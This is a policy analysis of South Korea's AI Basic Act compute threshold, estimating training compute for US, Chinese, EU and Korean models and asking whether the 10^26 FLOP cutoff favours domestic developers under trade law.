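In that test, the method overestimated the training compute of all three Chinese models. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24. The second error would have wrongly put Qwen2.5 above the lower cutoff. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to doubt high estimates based on scores alone for Chinese models.

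Epoch AI's list does not include the Korean developers, but three of them publish enough to place at least one of their models relative to the cutoffs. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) states total training compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) from SK Telecom, a mobile operator, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Upstage, a start-up, give active parameters and token counts, so their totals can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

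The table shows each developer's largest model with a usable estimate.

| Home | Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | xAI | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high-precision | Above both |
| US | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative | Probably above both |
| US | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low-precision | Between; later models unknown |
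| US | Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low-precision | Between; later models unknown |
| US | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high-precision | Between; later models unknown |
| US | Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high-precision | Between |
| US | Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, from the company's own figure | On the lower cutoff |
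| China | Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low-precision | Between |
| China | ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high-precision | Between |
| China | Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, high-precision | Between |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low-precision | Between |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | Metabrain AI | 1.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low-precision | Between |
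| South Korea | SK Telecom | A.X K1 | 2.0 × 10^24 | Calculated from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* | Below both |
| South Korea | LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | 1.5 × 10^24 | *K-EXAONE Technical Report* | Below both; K-EXAONE 2.0 unknown |
| South Korea | Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Calculated from the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Below both |
| South Korea | Naver | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | No estimate | None | Unknown, probably below both |

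Meta was also training a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, when Epoch AI made the list. The provisional estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 for that model would still put Meta between the 10^25 and 10^26 cutoffs. Zhipu's place above the lower cutoff is more certain than the figure for GLM-4-Plus, because Epoch AI has a high-precision estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 for an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-4.

The list's biggest gap is closed models released since mid-2025, many of which have no published compute estimate. To reach 10^26, OpenAI needed only 1.6 times GPT-4.5's compute, and Google needed twice Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. The largest developers have been increasing training compute about fivefold a year, so OpenAI and Google have probably both passed the higher cutoff by now. The trend can't establish whether a particular model passed it, though, since GPT-5 seems to have used less compute than GPT-4.5.

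### Limits on the newer open models

Developers of open models let anyone download the parameters, so outsiders can usually find out how many are active. That sets a rough limit on training compute even when the token count is missing. Rearranging the formula gives the number of tokens needed to reach a cutoff:

D = C / (6 × N)

The active parameter counts in the next table come from three sources. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the download page for its newest model, gives the figures for that model and for three Chinese rivals. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* lists Mistral Medium 3.5 as a dense model with 128 billion parameters. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) reports 32 billion parameters, and the calculation assumes that all of them are active.

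| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 128 billion | 13 trillion | 130 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 417 trillion |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 37 billion | 38 trillion more than K-EXAONE | 444 trillion more than K-EXAONE |
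| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Naver | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 521 trillion |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 980 trillion |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and SK Telecom's entire pool of candidate text for A.X K2 was 16.2 trillion. A developer could plausibly train on 34 trillion tokens, for example by reusing good data, but 340 trillion would be about 21 times SK Telecom's pool. So none of these models is likely to be near 10^26, unless its developer spent several times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

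### Counting developers from three home countries

Epoch AI's list contains 12 developers. The table below counts them by home jurisdiction, assuming that each offers its models in all three markets and that duties depend only on the compute cutoff. It includes Inflection, although a total of exactly 10^25 would not meet the EU's requirement of "more than" 10^25.

| Home jurisdiction | Domestic developers at 10^25 | Domestic at 10^26 | Foreign developers at 10^25 | Foreign at 10^26 | Released by the higher cutoff |
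|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 10 foreign |
| EU | 1 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 domestic, 9 foreign |
| US | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 domestic, 5 foreign |

These figures are from mid-2025. If OpenAI and Google have since passed 10^26, the higher cutoff would exempt eight developers in each case: eight foreign ones for Korea, Mistral and seven foreign ones for the EU, and three domestic and five foreign ones for the US.

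### South Korea: every known model is below both cutoffs

Korean news reports tend to rank models by their total parameters, which makes the models look closer to the cutoffs than they are. Money Today (2026) listed K-EXAONE 2.0 at 750 billion, A.X K2 at 688 billion, Motif-3 at 314 billion and Solar Open 2 at 250 billion. Only 33 billion of A.X K2's parameters are active for each token, so the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for training on 8.5 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the lower cutoff. Using its total parameters instead would give 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above that cutoff.

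SK Telecom's newer model, A.X K2, also took less compute than its older one, A.X K1. Both have 33 billion active parameters, but SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on more tokens, about 10 trillion. The main table therefore lists A.X K1 for the company, even though A.X K2 is larger than A.X K1, which has 519 billion total parameters.

LG AI Research's figure of 1.52 × 10^24 matches the formula's result for 23 billion active parameters and 11 trillion tokens, and it covers only pre-training. The EU's broader method would also count the compute used for post-training, for generating private synthetic data, and for training any earlier model whose parameters the developer reused, so it could raise the Korean totals.

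Solar Open 2 is a good test of how much the wider count could add, because about 60% of its main 10-trillion-token training mixture is synthetic. If Upstage privately generated all 6 trillion of those tokens using a model with 100 billion active parameters, and discarded another 6 trillion, the generation would have taken 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Upstage also reused 5.7 billion parameters from Solar Open 1, which has 12 billion active parameters. If it had trained that model on 20 trillion tokens, the earlier run would add another 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

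1.1 × 10^24 + 2.4 × 10^24 + 1.4 × 10^24 = 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Even on these generous assumptions, Solar Open 2 would be at about half the lower cutoff.

Post-training makes little difference to SK Telecom's total. The 8.5 trillion tokens already include it, and the supervised part, in which the model learns from example answers, used only about 60.6 billion tokens, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2* download page. The company then ran reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. If the model made 100 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each prompt, generating and training on them would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3% of the total.

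Every Korean model with a known total is below even 10^25, so judging by public figures, raising the cutoff to 10^26 currently exempts only foreign developers. The Korean totals are all below 10^26 by a factor of at least 50, which supports the government's claim, reported by ZDNet Korea, that no domestic model met that standard.

There is some uncertainty about Naver and LG AI Research. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think would need 52 trillion training tokens to reach the lower cutoff, more than three times what Meta used for Llama 3.1, though Naver might have a larger model that it hasn't described publicly. K-EXAONE 2.0, which LG AI Research calls the largest model developed in Korea to date, is harder to judge against the cutoffs because LG built it by upcycling, which means expanding a trained model into a larger one and training it further. Its download page gives no token count, so the best available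 check is how many chips LG could have used.

### The sovereign AI project and its chips

All these Korean models except Naver's are products of a state competition to build a national foundation model. MSIT chose five teams in 2025, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI arm of the games company NC. The teams must design and pre-train their own models, and they aim for about 95% of the performance of the world's best. Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in the first evaluation on 15 January 2026, Digital Today reported. Motif Technologies joined in February and was eliminated in August. MSIT plans to choose two winners from the remaining three teams in early 2027.

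The state supplies chips as well as money and data, and the allotment has grown with each round. In 2025 each supported team could have 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 H100s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. For the first half of 2026, the allotment was equivalent to 768 B200s, which The Asia Business Daily broke down as 512 B200s plus 512 H100s. Each remaining team is now due to get about 1,000 B200s, according to *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (이, 2026), a column by a Korea University professor.

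SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were exceptions. They received no government chips at first because they rented chips to the government for the project. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* that SK Telecom planned to use Haein, its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200s. Digital Today says the company becomes eligible for state chips in the current round, the third.

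A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 of them perform:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that speed, a team would need about 129 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 3.5 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The assumption of 40% utilisation looks optimistic for a model of this kind, judging by SK Telecom's report. The company planned to pre-train A.X K2 for 70 days on 512 B200s, and training on 8.2 trillion tokens took 1.62 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 70 days, that is 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, or about 23% of the 16-bit peak. But SK Telecom trained with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilisation was nearer 12%. The real run may have been longer or shorter than planned.

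| Chips per team | 10^25 at 40% utilisation | 10^26 at 40% utilisation | 10^25 at SK Telecom's rate | 10^26 at SK Telecom's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 B200s (2025) | 251 days | 6.9 years | 431 days | 11.8 years |
| 768 B200s (early 2026) | 167 days | 4.6 years | 288 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 B200s (now) | 129 days | 3.5 years | 221 days | 6.0 years |

Digital Today reported that LG had from January to the end of June 2026 for the second round. If LG had used the equivalent of 768 B200s on a single run for all 181 days, at SK Telecom's rate per GPU, it would have performed about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the original K-EXAONE's 1.5 × 10^24 would bring the total for K-EXAONE 2.0 to 7.8 × 10^24, below the lower cutoff. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, slightly above that cutoff.

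The lower result is more likely. Teams need part of each round for preparing data, test runs and fine-tuning, so few could keep every chip on one run for six months. But LG may have had its own chips, which the state allotment would not include. K-EXAONE 2.0 is therefore probably below 10^25, though it is the only Korean model in the table that could plausibly exceed that. It can't be near 10^26 unless LG used many times more chips than the project gave it.

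With 1,000 chips, a team could now just pass the lower cutoff in a six-month round if everything went well. It would need about 7,100 B200s at 40% utilisation, or 12,200 at SK Telecom's rate, to reach the higher cutoff in the same time. The shortage of chips already limits what the teams train. SK Telecom had nearly twice as much candidate text as its compute allowed it to use, and LG's report attributes Korea's earlier focus on smaller models to a relative shortage of AI chips and data centres.

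This could change if the government concentrated its chips. 이 reports that the government is considering a separate frontier AI programme with large amounts of computing power, staff and capital, but has not made it official. If it gave one developer all 3,000 chips now intended for three teams, that developer would still need 14 months to reach 10^26 at 40% utilisation.

### The EU: Mistral is the one domestic developer released

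Mistral is the only European company on Epoch AI's list, with two models. Epoch AI estimated the first, Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by combining its reported training cost with a French cloud company's prices. If the true figure were 10% lower, the model would fall below the lower cutoff. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is higher, at 2.1 × 10^25. If it were off by up to a factor of 2.2, the average error of the benchmark method, the true total would be between 9.5 × 10^24 and 4.6 × 10^25, a range that lies almost entirely between the two cutoffs.

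Mistral Medium 3.5 provides evidence that doesn't depend on costs or benchmark scores. It has 128 billion active parameters, so 13 trillion training tokens are enough to reach the lower cutoff of 10^25. If Mistral trained it on as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1, its total would be 1.2 × 10^25. With 10 trillion tokens, close to what the Korean teams used, it would be 7.7 × 10^24, below the cutoff. Mistral would have needed 130 trillion tokens to reach the higher cutoff.

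Mistral is very probably above the EU's cutoff because of Mistral Large 2, and almost certainly below 10^26. If the EU moved to the higher cutoff, Mistral would have only the basic duties and not the Article 55 ones, unless the Commission designated one of its models.

On the mid-2025 figures, the same move would release Mistral and nine foreign developers, including Meta and Nvidia. Mistral is the only EU developer on the list, so the EU's duties would then apply only to foreign developers.

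The 22 models whose training compute Epoch AI is uncertain about could add a developer or two to those between the cutoffs. They are very unlikely to change the result at 10^26, because Epoch AI believes all of them are below 10^25.

### The United States: only American developers above 10^26

All five foreign developers in Epoch AI's list are below the American cutoff. Zhipu comes closest, but it would reach the cutoff only if GLM-4-Plus used 2.8 times the listed figure of 3.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI's test suggests that the figure for a Chinese model is more likely to be too high than too low. The newer open models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba would each need hundreds of trillions of training tokens to reach the cutoff.

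There is much less evidence about which developers are above 10^26. Epoch AI considers its estimate for Grok 3 high-precision, and xAI would be below the cutoff only if that estimate were more than 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but calls that figure speculative, and its notes give a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the cutoff. On published estimates alone, xAI is the only developer clearly above the American cutoff.

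The list of two models above 10^26 has changed since April 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used Epoch AI's data to estimate that about 30 public models were above 10^25 that month and two were above 10^26. Anthropic did not release Claude Opus 4 until May, so the second model in April must have been a different one, and Epoch AI has since lowered or withdrawn its estimate for that model. Both counts were early, and Epoch AI expects fixed thresholds to cover a large number of models in time.

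The higher cutoff leaves out some American developers too. Meta, Nvidia and Inflection are all below 10^26 on the available estimates, and OpenAI and Google would be as well if the mid-2025 figures were still current. Under a 10^25 cutoff, all seven American developers would have models at or above the line, as would Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei, Mistral and Aramco.

Some of those foreign developers might have no duties even under a lower American cutoff. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model that a company trains and offers only in another jurisdiction, such as China. A Chinese developer that sells a closed model only at home would therefore be outside the American rules at any cutoff. For developers that offer their models in the US, whether they have duties depends on whether the cutoff is 10^25 or 10^26.

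Outsiders can judge which side of a cutoff a model falls on more reliably for the open Chinese models than for the closed American ones, because an open model's known active parameter count limits how much compute its developer could plausibly have used. ByteDance is an exception among the Chinese developers because its Doubao models are closed. The 2.5 × 10^25 estimate is also for a model from before mid-2025. ByteDance would have needed four times that compute to reach 10^26, which is less than a year's growth for the largest developers, whose compute grows fivefold a year.

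## Does the higher cutoff favour domestic developers?

Critics of South Korea's cutoff disagree about whom it helps. Some think it protects Korean developers, while Korean companies complain that the Act will bind them and let foreign rivals escape. American industry groups object that the cutoff mainly affects American developers. The government says the cutoff applies equally to everyone.

### Protection while Korean firms catch up

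Privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the September 2025 draft decree put promoting industry so far ahead of regulation that the regulation became largely symbolic. Min noted that the government had renamed the Act's oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee. MSIT chose not to use its power to add new uses to the high-impact list, and it promised a pause on fines that would in effect suspend the rules. In Min's view, a cutoff ten times the EU's was part of the same effort to narrow the law's reach, because very few models would ever meet it.

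The ministry's promise to impose only the minimum necessary requirements supports this reading. So does the budget, because a government that spends heavily to build up an industry has an obvious reason not to burden it. According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, the government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025.

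But Min's evidence shows only that MSIT wanted light regulation, not that it wanted lighter regulation for Korean firms than for foreign ones. Min describes the law as a shield for corporations in general. If the aim had been to burden foreign rivals, a cutoff of 10^25 would have been the better choice. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, it would have covered twelve foreign developers and no Korean ones, while 10^26 covered only two developers, both foreign.

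The cutoff could still protect Korean developers later. SK Telecom's A.X K1 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a Korean developer started there and increased its training compute fivefold each year, as the largest developers have, it would reach the two cutoffs after:

ln 5 / ln 5 = 1 year, and ln 50 / ln 5 ≈ 2.4 years

The higher cutoff would exempt SK Telecom from the safety duties for about 1.4 years. If its compute only doubled each year, it would reach the lower cutoff after 2.3 years and the higher one after 5.6, so the exemption would last 3.3 years. This slower growth is plausible, since the company's latest model used less compute than the one before.

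This would benefit a company that is catching up, but not before 2027. Foreign developers between the cutoffs already have this benefit.

### A rule that names no nationality

Under the Act and its decree, the safety duties don't depend on where the developer of a high-compute model has its headquarters. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so moving a data centre out of the country wouldn't exempt a company. If the government was right in January 2026 that no model anywhere met the conditions, a position that ZDNet Korea found repeated in the foreign press, the safety duties didn't apply to any developer at that time, Korean or foreign.

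The higher cutoff also helps foreign developers more than Korean ones at present. The mid-2025 counts show how the benefit is distributed.

| Home of developer | Covered at 10^25 | Covered at 10^26 | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the cutoff exempts more developers from the United States than from any other country. It also raises the American share of covered developers from 58% to 100%. Meta gains from the change, while xAI keeps its duties as Meta, Zhipu and Mistral lose theirs. If OpenAI and Google have since passed 10^26, they are in the same position as xAI.

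The rule is therefore neutral in its wording and towards foreign developers as a group, but not towards each of them. A leading developer can fairly say that the cutoff favours its smaller competitors, including Korean ones. Whether that advantage matters depends on how much the duties cost and whether Korea enforces them.

### Reverse discrimination

Korean companies have the opposite worry, *yeokchabyeol*, or reverse discrimination. MSIT can send inspectors to an office in Seoul and collect a fine from a Korean company, but it has much less power over managers and servers in California. 곽 (2026), a reporter at Seoul Shinmun, described this concern in the week the Act took effect. An industry source in the article cited Coupang, a US-based retailer that operates mainly in Korea, as a recent example of a company trying to avoid Korean law. The same source feared that other countries would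 retaliate against Korean AI companies if Korea penalised theirs. The risk of retaliation makes the complaint more plausible, because it gives the government a reason to be lenient with foreign firms.

The Act's answer is the domestic representative. Article 36 requires an AI business operator with no address or place of business in Korea to appoint one if it meets any of four criteria. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, sets them out from the final decree:

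- revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $681 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea during the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine under the Act for disobeying a corrective order.

The first test counts revenue worldwide. A company that earns in dollars can meet it without selling more if the won weakens, because the decree converts revenue at the year's average exchange rate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) named OpenAI and Google as meeting the criteria.

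A representative submits the results of the Article 32 safety measures to MSIT, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact AI, and supports the company's measures for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. It can be a person or a company and need not be Korean, but must have an address in Korea. The foreign company must give the representative's contact details to MSIT and publish them online.

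An industry source told ZDNet Korea that if the representative does no practical work for the foreign company, the government will struggle to hold it responsible when something goes wrong. The lawyer 이 replies that a representative who has to check documents and deal with the ministry is more than a mailbox. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out its tasks, the Act also treats the foreign company as having broken it.

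That last rule establishes who is legally responsible, but it doesn't help MSIT collect a fine or obtain documents from abroad. A representative could perform all its duties and still have no authority over the engineers who hold the training records.

The early record supports the critics. ZDNet Korea reported that by 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, Anthropic was the only company that had both appointed a representative and completed its filing. Google had applied and was correcting its application, while OpenAI had not finished. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won (about $13,500), whether it is a first or a third violation, and MSIT is holding back fines during the grace period.

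Some in the industry thought the companies delayed because they already had contacts with MSIT, so a formal appointment seemed less urgent. Others thought companies were waiting to see whether the rule would change. A bill from May 2026 would require them to choose their Korean subsidiary first as their representative, if they have one, and to keep a named person available. According to MSIT, a company with a subsidiary still needs a representative if its headquarters abroad runs the service.

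Korea's privacy law has a similar rule, and companies have used it much as the critics predict. Before a stricter version took effect in October 2025, the privacy regulator checked foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries. Sixteen of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another separate company instead of their subsidiary. Others, including Airbnb, Temu and Oracle, had appointed their subsidiary.

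Evidence from other fields is mixed. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), another ITIF report, found that the average antitrust fine on an American company from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times the average on a Korean one, or three times when fines for abuse of a dominant position were excluded. Larger companies and graver offences tend to bring larger fines, so these averages don't establish bias, but they do show that a Korean regulator can penalise foreign firms. However, The Korea Herald's *US Section 301 probe puts Korea's digital rules in spotlight* reported in early 2026 that fines of 68 billion won on Google and Apple, which a regulator had approved in 2023 over app-store payments, still had not been imposed.

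The complaint is partly justified for the Act as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the compute cutoff yet. No Korean developer is known to be above 10^26, so none is carrying out Article 32 duties that a foreign developer is avoiding. The duties that bind Korean companies today concern labelling and high-impact uses. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% had no system for complying with the Act. Raising or lowering the cutoff would not help those start-ups.

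### What the safety duties cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what Article 32 costs a developer. The best indirect evidence is the comments on the draft decree from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group that includes Google, Meta and Amazon. CCIA criticised the compute cutoff but called the requirements themselves "not onerous" and in line with what companies already did voluntarily. This admission is credible because a trade group has reason to exaggerate a burden on its members.

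Compliance still takes substantial work. Under MSIT's guidelines, as Eichen describes them, the developer must look for risks through research, past incidents and red-team tests, and update its findings every quarter. People independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess those risks, and reassess them after each fix to see whether it worked. A dedicated team must handle incidents, and everyone involved in the system needs training on the procedures. The developer has three months to send MSIT its documents after determining that a system is covered, and one month to update them if a change increases the risk.

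If this takes ten people at $300,000 each a year, it costs $3 million a year. The table compares that with the cost of chip time for a training run, using early-2024 prices and 16-bit numbers. It also applies the highest estimate from The Future Society's study of the EU rules, 1.34% of the investment in a model, to the chip cost alone.

| Cost | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
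| Chip time, no waste | $14 million | $140 million |
| Compliance at 1.34% of chip cost | $190,000 | $1.9 million |
| Compliance with a ten-person team | $3 million | $3 million |
| Korea's maximum fine | $20,300 | $20,300 |

If most of the compliance cost is a fixed team, it adds about 2% to the cost of the larger run and 21% to the cost of the smaller one. This difference is the best economic argument for the higher cutoff, which exempts the developers for whom a fixed cost is the heaviest burden. If the compliance cost rises in proportion to investment, the argument largely disappears. The actual cost probably falls between these two cases, because a larger model needs more testing but not another compliance team.

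The developers above 10^26 can also reuse much of their compliance work. Anthropic and xAI already have duties in California, and in the EU if they offer their models there. In Korea, they may need to do little more than prepare Korean documents, meet the reporting deadlines and pay a representative. A Korean developer that sold only at home would have to do all the compliance work for one market.

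The ten-person team costs nearly 150 times the maximum fine. A company that cared only about money would ignore the duties and pay any fine it received. The companies most likely to comply are those that would have done the work anyway, so the cutoff is unlikely to put a covered American developer at much of a disadvantage.

### Relief for firms that build on another company's AI

The cutoff can also help or hurt a Korean company that does not train a large model itself, because a firm that substantially modifies another developer's AI can take on the Article 32 duties. According to Eichen, the guidelines' examples of such modifications include fine-tuning that alters a system's risks, changing its architecture and integrating it with high-impact AI.

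The higher cutoff has one benefit for Korean firms that doesn't depend on their catching up with foreign developers. Suppose a Korean company adapts Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for a hospital. Under a cutoff of 10^25, the company could take on the safety duties for the adapted system if the other two conditions held. Under the actual cutoff of 10^26, it doesn't, because the total compute is too low. A foreign company adapting the same model for Korean customers would benefit equally, but Korean companies probably do more of the adapting for the Korean market.

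The Act's explicit relief for firms that build on a compliant developer's work appears separately, in the rules for high-impact AI. The decree treats a company using an AI system as having taken the required measures on risk management, explanation or user protection if the developer has already taken them and the company hasn't made a major change to the system's functions. Min thought this would free most businesses that use AI from significant responsibility.

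Eichen reads the guidelines more narrowly. The company has to adopt the developer's measures as its own and add measures for the risks of its own service, and it must still provide human oversight and keep its own documents. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system, which is one of the most obvious ways to use a foreign model, counts as a developer itself and can't rely on the relief for that change.

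The relief also depends on whether the developer has followed the Korean rules. If a foreign developer has ignored them, a Korean company that buys its finished system would have to do the compliance work itself. Weak enforcement against foreign developers would then raise costs for Korean companies, which is a more concrete form of reverse discrimination than most of those the critics describe.

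In *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)* (2025), the software trade association BSA asked MSIT to delete the relief. It argued that most companies adjust or fine-tune the systems they buy, so they couldn't tell when a change had become major. It also said that only the company running a service can supervise it properly. Both points are reasonable, but deleting the provision would leave small Korean firms with more duplicate work.

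### When a neutral threshold counts as discrimination

A rule can be discriminatory under trade law even if it never mentions nationality. Under Article XVII of the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, a country that has opened a service sector must treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own, an obligation known as national treatment. A rule that is identical for both groups still breaches this obligation if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. KORUS, the free-trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, also includes a national treatment obligation.

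If Korea required a $50 million audit every year for any model above 10^26, and Korean developers sold similar chatbots to the same customers using smaller models, the United States would have a serious case. The rule would raise the price of American products without affecting their Korean rivals.

CCIA argued that the actual cutoff could make the rule fall disproportionately on American companies while excluding Korean and Chinese competitors, which might conflict with Korea's commitments under WTO rules and KORUS. It cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used far less compute than models above the cutoff but that CCIA considered comparable to them.

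DeepSeek's published figures, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU cutoff as well. The example is therefore a weaker argument against 10^26 in particular than it seems, but it does show that compute thresholds can miss efficient models.

CCIA's remark that the duties are not onerous also undermines its trade argument, because a duty that costs a company very little can hardly change the conditions of competition. The argument is weaker still while MSIT says that no model is covered. It would become stronger if the ministry started enforcing the duties, made them more expensive, or set the conditions in a way that exempted a Korean model above the cutoff.

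Korea would probably defend the rule as a safety measure. The WTO agreement allows exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The technical objections to compute could matter in law here, because a government will find it harder to show that a compute threshold is necessary if the threshold misses many dangerous models.

### What industry groups and trade officials asked for

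CCIA, BSA and ITIF all want Korea to stop using compute to decide who has safety duties, but only CCIA gives discrimination as one of its reasons.

| Group | On the compute cutoff | On foreign companies |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Assess capabilities instead; if the cutoff stays, apply it only to base models and review it regularly | The cutoff may discriminate against US developers |
| BSA | Use a risk-based test, and let a company submit evidence that its model poses no serious risk | Count revenue from Korean users, and make the representative a contact point without liability |
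| ITIF | Have Korea's AI Safety Research Institute test models after release | Drop the revenue and user tests, and oversee high-impact systems wherever the provider is based |

ITIF's complaint about unequal treatment concerns Article 36, which it says singles out foreign firms and creates loopholes for domestic ones. This overstates the problem, because a Korean company already has an address where the ministry can reach it, and the representative gives a foreign company something similar. But the tests for who needs a representative do match risk poorly, since a large foreign company can need one because of revenue it earned outside Korea. BSA's proposal to count only Korean revenue would fix that. BSA also wants the representative to be only a contact point, which Korean companies fear is already the case.

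American officials have complained about many Korean digital rules, but there is no clear public sign that they objected to the 10^26 cutoff in particular. In a joint fact sheet issued in November 2025, after months of tariff talks, the two governments promised that digital laws would not discriminate against American companies, and gave network usage fees and online platform regulation as examples.

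The same subjects came up in 2026. In January, a report attached to a US House spending bill said that a Korean platform bill targeted American companies and would help Chinese ones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. Congress 'concerned' that Korea's proposed legislation updates may impede U.S. Big* (2026). CCIA makes the same argument about the cutoff. When the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced investigations of major trading partners under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair practices, The Korea Herald listed the Korean rules most likely to cause trouble. The list included the platform bill, limits on exporting map data, network fees and app-store payments, but not the AI Basic Act.

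USTR published its yearly report on trade barriers on 31 March 2026. The report again lists platform regulation, location data and network fees among its complaints, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier*. A new complaint did concern AI, but it was about how Korea buys AI infrastructure, as KEI's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026) notes. MSIT had allowed only Korean companies to bid for a project to supply AI chips and cloud services. A ministry official defended the limit by citing special circumstances, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Reporter’s Notebook] What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea’s Digital Barriers*.

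The bidding rule openly favoured Korean companies and involved large sums, which helps explain why it drew a complaint when the cutoff apparently did not. The cutoff could still draw one, because American pressure is growing. In a July 2026 interim report, the House Judiciary Committee called Korea's regulatory practices discriminatory towards American businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations*. The committee's inquiry began with Korea's investigation of a data breach at Coupang. South Korea says that its investigations follow domestic law and don't discriminate. USTR had not opened the separate Section 301 case that a petition sought over Coupang.

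### What goes unexamined between the cutoffs

The ten foreign developers that fall between the cutoffs on the mid-2025 list don't have to examine their models for MSIT. If each used a ten-person team, this work would cost them about $30 million a year in total, and less if they reused work from elsewhere.

For many of these models, the Korean public can benefit from the EU's rules. A developer that offers a model above 10^25 in Europe has to evaluate it and reduce systemic risks there, and most of those improvements should carry over to the version that Koreans use. But the EU assessment is about risks in the EU, so it may not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Korean as reliably as in English, or how well it could help someone attack a Korean power company. Article 32 also gives MSIT no right to see the results.

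The loss is larger for a model that a developer offers in Korea but not in Europe. A Chinese company could sell Korean customers a closed model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and have no safety duties in Korea or Europe. California's rules would not apply either, because they also start at 10^26 FLOP. The gap will matter more as training methods improve, because developers will need far less than 10^26 FLOP to train models as capable as those the Korean rule was written for.

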